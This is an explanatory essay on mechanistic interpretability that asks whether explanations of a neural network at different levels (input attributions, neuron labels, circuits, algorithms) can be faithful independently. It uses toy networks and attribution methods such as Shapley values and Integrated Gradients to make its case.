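# Whether explanations of a neural network at different levels can be faithful independently of one another

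## What explanations at each level claim

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small steps of arithmetic. Training sets the details of those steps without a programmer writing them, so people can read every number inside a finished network and still not know why it gives the answers it does. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out why, and they explain networks at several levels. They may list the parts of the input that affected the output, describe what a single unit inside the network responds to, identify the part of the network that produces a behavior, or write down the procedure the network follows.

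All four explanations can concern the same answer from the same network, but they make different claims, so checking one does not check the rest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against a related mistake, in which researchers get a promising result about, say, single neurons and then assume that the behaviour they care about is organised at that level too.

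### A network small enough to work by hand

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number fixed by training), adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total to get its activation on that input. One common rule, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, and the last layer produces the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat such a network as a chain of causes. Every variable gets its value from the variables that feed into it, and an experimenter can hold one variable at a chosen value and recompute the variables that depend on it.

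Large language models have more kinds of parts. Their input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of these models are transformers, in which attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each part adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later parts take as input.

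A small network, adder A, is enough to show what the levels are. It receives four digits, x, y, z and w, and should return the sum of the first three. The example extends one from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). Adder A has three neurons between input and output. Neuron 1 computes x + y, neuron 2 copies z and neuron 3 copies w. The output adds neurons 1 and 2, and gives neuron 3 a weight of zero. ReLU changes nothing, because digits are never negative. On the input 1, 2, 4, 9, the three neurons hold 3, 4 and 9, and the output is 7.

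### Four explanations of the same answer

One explanation for the output of 7 is that the first three digits mattered and the fourth did not. This is an attribution over inputs, and it usually comes with scores. Here the scores can be 1, 2, 4 and 0, the amounts by which the output falls when each digit in turn is set to zero. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the same idea for images, where the experimenter covers patches of pixels with grey squares and observes how the prediction changes. An attribution of this kind is a claim only about how the output depends on the input, not about what happens in between. The one above is false if changing w changes the output, or if changing x, y or z leaves it unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP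 Systems*, treat heat-maps, the coloured overlays that display such scores, as claims about relevance. Erasing the inputs a heat-map marks as most relevant should therefore change the decision, and erasing the least relevant should not.

Another answer is that neuron 1 responds to the first two digits taken together. That claim has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form concerns only when the neuron is active, and it fails if there are inputs where x + y is large and neuron 1 is quiet, or where neuron 1 is active for some unrelated reason. The stronger form adds that the neuron's activity has a matching effect on the output. Barez and colleagues have the stronger form in mind when they say what it takes for a neuron to stand for the concept "blue": it is active at the word "blue", near zero elsewhere, and pushing its activation up or down shifts the network's output towards or away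 from blue things. Neuron 3 shows why the difference matters. "It responds to the fourth digit" is perfectly true of neuron 3, and neuron 3 has nothing to do with the 7. (Many neurons in real networks are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, which makes even the weaker claim hard to state.)

A researcher might also answer that neurons 1 and 2 produce the output. This answer names a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that is responsible for a behaviour. It claims that the parts inside the circuit are necessary, so removing them should make the output worse, and that they are sufficient, so disabling everything outside the circuit should leave the output intact. The circuit would be wrong if the network needed neuron 3 to produce the output, or could produce it without neuron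 2. A circuit given only as a list of parts and connections shows where the computation happens, but not what neuron 1 does with the two digits it receives. Anyone can work that out from the weights of adder A, but nobody can do the same for a network with billions of weights.

The last answer describes a procedure that adds the first two digits and then adds the third. This algorithm-level explanation includes an intermediate variable, the partial sum, which appears in neither the input nor the output. To describe a network, the explanation also needs a mapping, a rule that matches activations to variables. Here the mapping matches neuron 1 to the partial sum, so the explanation is false if neuron 1 does not behave as a partial sum would.

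The word "feature" is ambiguous at all four levels. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out that in older machine learning a feature is an attribute of the input data, such as a column in a table, while in research on network internals it is a property that the network has come to encode. In adder A, the digit y is an input feature, and x + y is a learned feature because no input holds it and the network has to compute it. Barez and colleagues define a learned feature as a structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also causally influences it. This structure can be a single neuron, but it is often a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. To test a claim such as "the model relies on this feature", researchers therefore need to alter the input if the claim is about an input feature, and the inside of the network if it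 is about a learned one.

### Faithful, plausible, and faithful to what

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. "Add the first two digits, then add the third" is highly plausible because a person would do the sum that way, but that is not evidence of how the network does it. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give this judge.

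An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the more sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. They also think strict faithfulness is unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will disagree with it on some inputs. They think it is more sensible to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and over which inputs.

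The remaining question is what an explanation has to match. Adder B receives the same four digits as adder A, but its neuron 1 copies x, its neuron 2 computes y + z, and the output again adds neurons 1 and 2. On 1, 2, 4, 9, neurons 1 and 2 hold 1 and 6, and the output is 7. The two adders agree on every input. "Add the first two digits, then add the third" gives the right output for both networks, but only adder A computes the sum of the first two digits as an intermediate step.

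Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values, layer by layer, closely match the network's activations over a stated range of inputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses the more common name, mechanistic faithfulness, for much the same concern. Olah compares it to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list, so the list alone is not enough to identify which one ran.

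Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, though they left the merits of this assumption for later debate. Adders A and B are a counterexample, because they make the same predictions by different steps. A test that compares outputs on ordinary inputs can therefore show that an explanation is mechanistically wrong, when the outputs disagree, but can never show that it is right.

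### Changing the inside of a network

To learn more, an experimenter has to interfere with the network while it runs. The simplest way is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by overwriting its activation. On the input 1, 2, 4, 9, neuron 1 of adder A has an activation of 3. Overwriting it with zero changes the output to 0 + 4 = 4. The output drops by 3, which is an attribution score for the neuron, like the scores for the digits.

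*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the network and that there is no particular reason to treat it as neutral. Mean ablation instead uses the part's average over a reference set of inputs. Neuron 1 averages 9 across all digits, so the output becomes 9 + 4 = 13. Resample ablation uses the part's value on another input. On the input 5, 3, 8, 1, neuron 1 holds 8, so the output becomes 8 + 4 = 12. Optimal ablation uses whichever constant harms the network's performance least. The neuron's apparent contribution on the same input therefore depends on the replacement value, since zero lowers the output by 3, the mean raises it by 6 and the resampled value raises it by 5.

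These replacements differ in what they remove. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever those inputs share. If every reference input for adder A begins with a 1, neuron 1 averages 5.5, which still includes the contribution of that 1. This can be useful, since a researcher who wants to isolate one skill may prefer to leave general grammar intact. "Removing neuron 1" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment unless the replacement is also specified.

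Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (whether changing a part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the part does). Ablation tests relevance but does not by itself establish role. A neuron that computed 3x would also hold 3 on the input 1, 2, 4, 9, and setting it to zero would lower the output by the same 3.

An interchange intervention tests the role of an internal part. The experimenter runs the network on one input while setting that part to the value it takes on another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the first the base input and the second the source input. With 1, 2, 4, 9 as base and 5, 3, 8, 1 as source, the swap at neuron 1 changes adder A's output to 12. This is physically the same operation as the resample ablation, and Geiger, Harding and Icard note that it goes by both names, as well as activation patching. Someone testing an algorithm predicts the new output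 beforehand, whereas someone doing an ablation only checks whether the output changes. Here the partial sum should become 5 + 3 = 8 and the third digit is still 4, so the output should be 12, and adder A passes. Adder B gives the same outputs as adder A on all ordinary inputs, but it fails this test. The same swap puts 5 into its neuron 1 while neuron 2 still holds 2 + 4 = 6, so the output is 11.

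A single swap can succeed by luck. Had the source input been 5, 2, 8, 1, the prediction would have been 11, and adder B would have produced 11 as well. Over all pairs of inputs adder B passes one swap in ten, whenever the second digits happen to agree. For this reason researchers report the share of swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts, the interchange intervention accuracy. (When interventions on the algorithm and on the network match throughout, they speak of causal abstraction.)

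Whether an algorithm counts as a faithful explanation also depends on how its variables are mapped onto the network. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a network with two neurons that computes AND without error, returning true only when both inputs are 1. The natural mapping assigns one neuron to each input. Suppose the network runs on the inputs 0, 1, but neuron 1's value is replaced with the value it takes on the inputs 1, 1. The algorithm now has two true inputs and should return true, but the network returns false because its total is about −0.26, and it returns true only above zero. This mapping fails because the weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a blend of both. If the activations are rotated back by 20 degrees and values are swapped along the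 new axes, every swap gives the right output. A failed swap is therefore evidence against an algorithm and a mapping jointly.

### Marr's levels and these ones

Researchers in this field usually take the idea of levels from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed three for any system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes how those steps are physically carried out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites Marr's example of a cash register. The total must not depend on the order in which items are rung up, which is a fact about addition regardless of how the register works inside. The paper's own example is flight, where all birds face the same aerodynamics but different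 species flap and soar in different patterns. Adders A and B are the same at Marr's computational level but differ at the algorithmic level.

Marr's levels are three kinds of question about a whole system. Inputs, neurons, circuits and algorithms do not match these levels, because the step from a neuron to a circuit is a change in size, while the step from a circuit to an algorithm is a change in the kind of description. Ku and colleagues put both neurons and circuits under implementation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, about which there is little left to discover. An attribution over inputs does not clearly fit any of Marr's levels, since it gives neither the problem the system solves nor the steps it takes to solve it.

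Once a researcher labels each part of a circuit with its role, the circuit becomes an algorithm-level explanation with its mapping built in. It would be unsurprising if the labeled circuit and the algorithm were faithful together, so a test of independence should compare the algorithm with the unlabeled circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that much of the dispute over whether different networks learn the same solution comes from comparisons that also mixed levels of abstraction.

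### Two senses of independence

Whether explanations at different levels can be faithful independently is two questions. One is about logical independence, or whether the truth at one level can stay fixed while the truth at another varies. It is not enough that an explanation at one level can be faithful while one at another is not, since anyone can pair a true explanation with a false one. The two adders show that the truth can vary in this way. The scores 1, 2, 4 and 0 are faithful to both networks, and so is a circuit that names only neurons 1 and 2, but "add the first two digits, then add the third" is faithful only to adder A. (A circuit drawn with its connections would differ between the networks, because y feeds a different neuron in each.) Independence may not hold in the other direction, because someone who knew every step of adder A could work out what happens when any digit changes,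 and from that the correct scores.

The other question is whether explanations at different levels are evidentially independent, meaning that evidence that one is faithful should not change confidence in another. Logically independent claims can still be evidence for each other, as a wet street is evidence of rain. A finding raises the probability of a hypothesis only if the finding is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Adder A's and adder B's procedures are both certain to produce the scores 1, 2, 4 and 0, so the scores cannot distinguish between those two, though they rule out any procedure that includes the fourth digit in its sum. How much an attribution reveals about an algorithm therefore depends on which alternative algorithms are still possible, and nobody has a complete list of those for a trained network.

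## Input attributions and the rule that combines the inputs

Adders A and B get the same scores because all they do is add. When a network only adds, each input contributes independently of the others, and an attribution can list those contributions. Few networks only add. A loan model may count a short credit history against an applicant only if the applicant also owes a lot, and then there is no obvious way to divide the effect between the two facts. The most widely used attribution methods divide it by a fixed formula, which loses information about how the inputs combined. Their designers also wanted any two networks with the same outputs to get the same scores, whatever happens inside them.

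### Two ways to divide up an output

Both main methods need a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. Their scores divide the difference between the network's output on the actual input and its output on the baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they share out a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input features. Start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes when input i switches. The Shapley value of input i is the average of that change over every possible order of switching:

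φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and no others, switch before i. (SHAP, the best-known family of methods built on this formula, usually fills in the missing inputs with values from a dataset instead of a single baseline.)

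Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the inputs together. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the slope of the output along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the function the network computes, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The derivative is the rate at which the output changes with input i at point α on the line between them. Programs approximate the integral by summing this derivative at 20 to 300 points.

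Using only the slope at the input would take less computation, but it can miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Integrated Gradients accumulates the slope from x = 0 to x = 2, so it includes the rise and gives x a score of 1.

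Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. Both methods give scores of 1, 2, 4 and 0 for either adder on the input 1, 2, 4, 9 with a baseline of zeros.

### AND, OR and the average

Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and three rules for combining them. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the average outputs half their sum. All three rules output 1 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on the baseline (0, 0).

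Under AND, the first input to switch from 0 to 1 adds nothing and the second adds 1. Under OR, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing, and under the average each input adds 1/2 whenever it switches. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each input a Shapley value of 1/2 under all three rules. Integrated Gradients also gives each input a score of 1/2 in small networks that compute AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the AND network's output is flat for the first half and then climbs, while the OR network's output climbs and then goes flat, but the scores are the same because the integral keeps only the total change.

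So "half and half" is a correct attribution for AND, OR and the average, even though the three rules respond differently when one input is set back to 0. The output drops to 0 under AND, stays at 1 under OR, and halves under the average.

An interaction score recovers this difference by subtracting the effects of switching each of two inputs alone from the effect of switching both together. For inputs 1 and 2, it is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), where ∅ means every input is at its baseline. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, define this score for sets of any size and call it a discrete derivative.

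| Rule | Output with neither input on | With one on | With both on | Attributions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |

A positive interaction score means each input requires the other to have its effect, and a negative score means either input can substitute for the other. For two on-off inputs, the attributions, the interaction score and the baseline output are enough to reconstruct the whole rule.

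With more than two inputs, pairwise interactions are not enough to identify the combining rule. For the AND of three inputs, every attribution is 1/3, and every pair has an interaction of zero as long as the remaining input stays at its baseline. The average of three inputs has the same scores, so only a three-way term distinguishes the two rules. A full account needs a term for every non-empty subset of inputs, which means 1,023 terms for ten inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has nearly 50 million pairs alone. Interaction scores therefore recover only part of the combining rule, and usually a small part in large networks.

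The loss matters in practice. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks these reasons by Shapley value. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high credit utilisation add 4 to a risk score, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The Shapley formula splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the rule were an OR, so that a short history or high utilisation alone was enough to add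 the 4 points, the Shapley values would still be 2 and 2, but correcting only one of them would not lower the score.

### Two networks that compute the same minimum

AND and OR are different functions, so anyone who can run the network on enough inputs can tell them apart. A harder case for attributions is a pair of networks that compute the same function by different steps. Take two networks that return the smaller of two inputs, each with one hidden unit:

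- Min-1 computes x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It starts from x₁ and subtracts any excess over x₂.
- Min-2 computes x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). It starts from x₂ and subtracts any excess over x₁.

On the input (0.4, 0.9), the hidden unit of Min-1 receives −0.5, so it is inactive and the output is x₁, or 0.4. The hidden unit of Min-2 receives +0.5, so it is active and the output is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

x₁ is the smaller input at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.9) except the baseline. The output therefore rises one for one with x₁ and does not respond to small changes in x₂. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and x₂ a score of 0.9 × 0 = 0. Both networks get these scores, but the zero arises differently in each. In Min-1, x₂ feeds only a unit that is switched off. In Min-2, x₂ feeds both the output and the active hidden unit, and the two effects cancel.

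Shapley values divide the 0.4 differently, at 0.2 each, because neither input can raise the minimum above 0 on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement for the minimum at (1, 3) and called the choice between the answers "somewhat subjective". Shapley values also fail to distinguish the two networks, as does the interaction score, which is 0.4 for both. Telling them apart requires intervening inside the networks. Overwriting the hidden unit with zero leaves Min-1's output at 0.4 but changes Min-2's to 0.9.

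### Why the blindness is deliberate

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes this result a requirement. Under its axiom of implementation invariance, two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must get identical attributions. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already described this as the ideal.

Sundararajan and colleagues give two arguments for the axiom. The first is that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and this definition doesn't refer to how the network is built. The second is that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on arbitrary details such as the random starting point. They think it undesirable for the scores to vary with such details.

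"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" faults two established methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), because their results can depend on the intermediate steps a network uses to compute a function. Both methods work backwards from the output through each layer using discrete gradients, which are ratios of changes relative to a baseline. Integrated Gradients uses true slopes, and the chain rule of calculus guarantees that these are the same whichever intermediate steps the network takes. Discrete gradients lack this guarantee when several inputs meet at one unit.

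Their counterexample is a pair of networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). The first subtracts 1 after applying the inner ReLU to x₁, and the second subtracts it before. The values reaching the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so the networks compute the same function. At (3, 1), both output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks.

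Composing discrete gradients by hand shows where DeepLIFT departs from this. In the network that subtracts late, the total reaching the outer ReLU rises from −1 at the baseline to 1, while the output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of output change to input change is 1/2, so x₁ scores 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ scores −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In the network that subtracts early, the total rises from 0 to 1, as does the output, so the ratio is 1. The inner unit for x₁ rises by only 2, so the scores are 2 and −1.

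This difference in scores is a defect for someone deciding which input to change, because the two networks respond identically to every change. It is less clearly a defect for someone studying the mechanism, because it comes from a real difference in where the subtraction happens. But nobody could infer the position of the subtraction from the scores 2 and −1 without already having the weights, so DeepLIFT's sensitivity to implementation does not make it a way to find the algorithm.

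The axiom is still in use. SHAP satisfies it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), and so does any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) retains it for attributions that follow a causal graph of the inputs. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends it to interaction scores, which it says should describe the model's decisions and not "unimportant aspects of model structure". It criticizes an earlier method for inferring interactions from a network's first layer, since networks that compute the same function can have very different first layers.

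Whether those aspects are unimportant depends on the question. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) accepts that attribution methods could depend on the implementation, and attribution between a network's internal parts has to. But by definition, a method that obeys the axiom cannot distinguish Min-1 from Min-2, even with scores for every input and every baseline, so computing the scores better would not help. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs "or the logic employed by the network".

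### What a score leaves open about the function itself

Attributions that satisfy the axiom can still be informative about the function, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), shows that a single attribution can also leave much of the function undetermined. The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

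Even with one input, a score that satisfies completeness does not determine how the output responds to a small change in that input. Completeness forces the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and three models all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises steadily throughout. The second's reaches 1 halfway and stays flat. The third's rises to 1.5 halfway, then falls, and is still falling as it passes through 1 at the input. The score is 1 for all three, but a small increase in the input raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's.

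Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. Their result covers any input, any of its features and any window around that feature's value. For any behaviour of the output as the feature moves within the window, and any number, some model has that behaviour, and every complete and linear method applied to that model gives the feature exactly that number as its score.

The proof needs two assumptions:

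- **Room to vary.** The feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline must put some weight outside the window. An all-black image, for example, is far from most photographs.
- **A rich enough class of models.** The possible models must include ones that follow the chosen behaviour inside the window and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this. Linear models cannot, and for them most attribution methods do identify the behaviour correctly.

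The scores therefore cannot guarantee a correct answer about whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted chance of a loan. For any rule that a user applies to the scores, the worst-case rates of correct answers for models where income helps and for models where income hurts add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. Because these are worst cases over all the possible models, the theorem does not establish how well the scores perform on networks that people actually train.

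For the simple family of functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time, given a suitable baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per network, they moved individual features by up to 10% of their range in each direction and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the change in the network's output, or whether the output changed much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two related local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method clearly beat chance on the image datasets.

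This is a problem with completeness and distant baselines more than with input scores in general. The plain gradient also satisfies implementation invariance, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, reach a similar conclusion by defining a score as locally faithful if its sign matches the direction the output moves when the feature increases slightly. They show that for smooth classifiers, any method with guarantees comparable to the gradient's must give the same signs as the gradient.

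However, the guarantee holds only for small changes to the input. One of their examples is a classifier that flags values far from zero. Its probability falls from 0.56 to 0.5 as the input goes from −0.5 to 0, then rises to 0.73 at 1, so no single sign describes the input's effect. To learn about larger changes, a user can run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether a model that changes gradually depends on a group of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

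### Models that agree on the label and not on the attribution

Two models can also give the same predictions on a dataset while computing different functions. If two columns of a table are identical in every record, a model that uses only the left column can give the same predictions as a model that uses only the right one. A correct attribution would credit only the left column for the first model and only the right column for the second.

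Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how much attributions can differ between similarly accurate models. The study trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 360 models. Four kinds were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests), and the fifth was logistic regression, which is linear. Average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost. Thackshanaramana kept the test cases on which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of them, and compared how each pair of models ranked the input features by SHAP value. The comparison used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

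The average correlation over 93,510 comparisons was 0.57, and 35.4% fell below 0.5. Pairs of tree models averaged 0.68, while pairs of a tree model and logistic regression averaged 0.42. The differences extended to major inputs, with 76.8% of pairs differing on at least one of their top three. In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the main factor for defendants whom both models labelled high-risk was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in logistic regression.

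Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. The main evidence is that, on identical training data, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. The comparison between seeds is a weaker control than it looks, because a perfect correlation with no spread suggests that changing the seed had no effect and the study compared each model with a copy of itself.

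The study also used different procedures to compute SHAP for trees and for logistic regression. According to Gevaert and Saeys, the two procedures remove inputs in different ways, so part of the gap may come from the procedures. When Thackshanaramana instead used LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, the gap between tree-tree and tree-linear pairs shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 on the five datasets tested. Thackshanaramana accepts that neural networks also do not fit the account neatly. Pairs of them averaged only 0.55, and 34.4% fell below 0.5, not far from the 40% to 49% for pairs of different types.

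The broader finding that a shared label is weak evidence of a shared attribution holds whatever the cause. Unlike Min-1 and Min-2, however, these models compute different functions if their SHAP values really differ, even where their labels match, because exact SHAP values depend only on the function and the data used to fill in missing inputs.

### How researchers test an input attribution

Most tests of an attribution alter the input and compare the change in the output with what the scores imply. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight of these tests in a common form. Four of them show the range:

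- **Deletion.** Remove inputs in order of their scores, highest first, and average the drop in the model's output as more of them go. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly.
- **Comprehensiveness.** Remove all the inputs that the explanation picks out. The output should fall a lot.
- **Sufficiency.** Keep only those inputs and remove the rest. The output should hardly fall.
- **Infidelity.** Alter the input in many ways, use the scores to predict each change in the output, and average the squared errors. Lower is better.

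Deleting part of an input can lower the output for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image with missing patches may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They could find no empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. One remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that is trained to restore masked words, so inputs with masked words resemble its training data.

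Even with clean deletions, the tests can rank the same explanations in different orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs, all switched on, and an output of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They then compare three attributions, taking the two highest-scoring inputs as each one's selection:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
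|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one test. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 perfectly predict the effect of removing any single input, but rank last on the other two tests. Inputs 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, but adding input 3 raises it to 19. Input 1 matters most, but only when certain other inputs are present.

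Shanklin and colleagues think such disagreements arise because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, not from measurement error. In their view, an explanation has to be accurate about something, and a list of important inputs does not specify what. The list may mean that the output depends on those inputs, or that those inputs are enough to produce it. Each test checks only one of these claims, and they argue that the choice between them has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

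Whether these tests agree also depends on the combining rule. If the output were a plain sum of separate contributions, the attribution that listed those contributions would do at least as well as any other on infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The test results diverge when inputs interact, and AND and OR are the extreme cases. Suppose an explanation picks out only x₁ at the input (1, 1). Under AND, the output changes from 1 to 0 whether x₁ is removed or is the only input kept, so the explanation gets the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. Under OR, neither change affects the output, so the scores are reversed. Reporting both sufficiency and comprehensiveness therefore gives information about the combining rule that the attributions of 1/2 and 1/2 left out.

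The tests don't help identify the mechanism, though, because all eight use only the model's outputs on the original input and on altered ones. Resetting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 0.4 to 0 in both Min-1 and Min-2, which in both cases is equally strong evidence against the attribution of zero that Integrated Gradients gave x₂. Any explanation that passes for one network passes for the other with the same scores. A pass is therefore evidence only of behavioural faithfulness, and only over the comparisons that the researcher made.

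Attributions can nevertheless help researchers discover how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, and noticed that several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. They inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. The scores could reveal this flaw because it changed the function the network computed, but the researchers still had to inspect the architecture to identify it.

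## What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

The neuron is the smallest part of a network that researchers usually describe, typically with a short label such as "years" or "words about movement". Such a label can be a claim about which inputs activate the neuron (an activation claim) or about how the output changes when the neuron's activation changes (an effect claim).

A neuron's incoming weights and the layers before it determine when it is active, while its outgoing weights and the layers after it determine what that activity does. Training adjusts both sets of weights together, so what activates a neuron often matches what the neuron does, but the network's arithmetic doesn't require them to match.

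### One label, two claims

In adder A, "the fourth digit" is a true activation claim about neuron 3 but a false effect claim, because the neuron's outgoing weight is zero. A description can also be a true effect claim but a false activation claim. Suppose a small network scores photographs for whether they show a cat, and one of its inputs is 1 if there is a sofa and 0 otherwise. Neuron Q copies this input and, when active, adds 1 to the cat score, because the cats in the training photographs often sat on sofas. "Cat" is a true effect claim about Q, because Q's activity always raises the cat score. It is a false activation claim, because Q is active for an empty sofa and inactive for a cat on a lawn.

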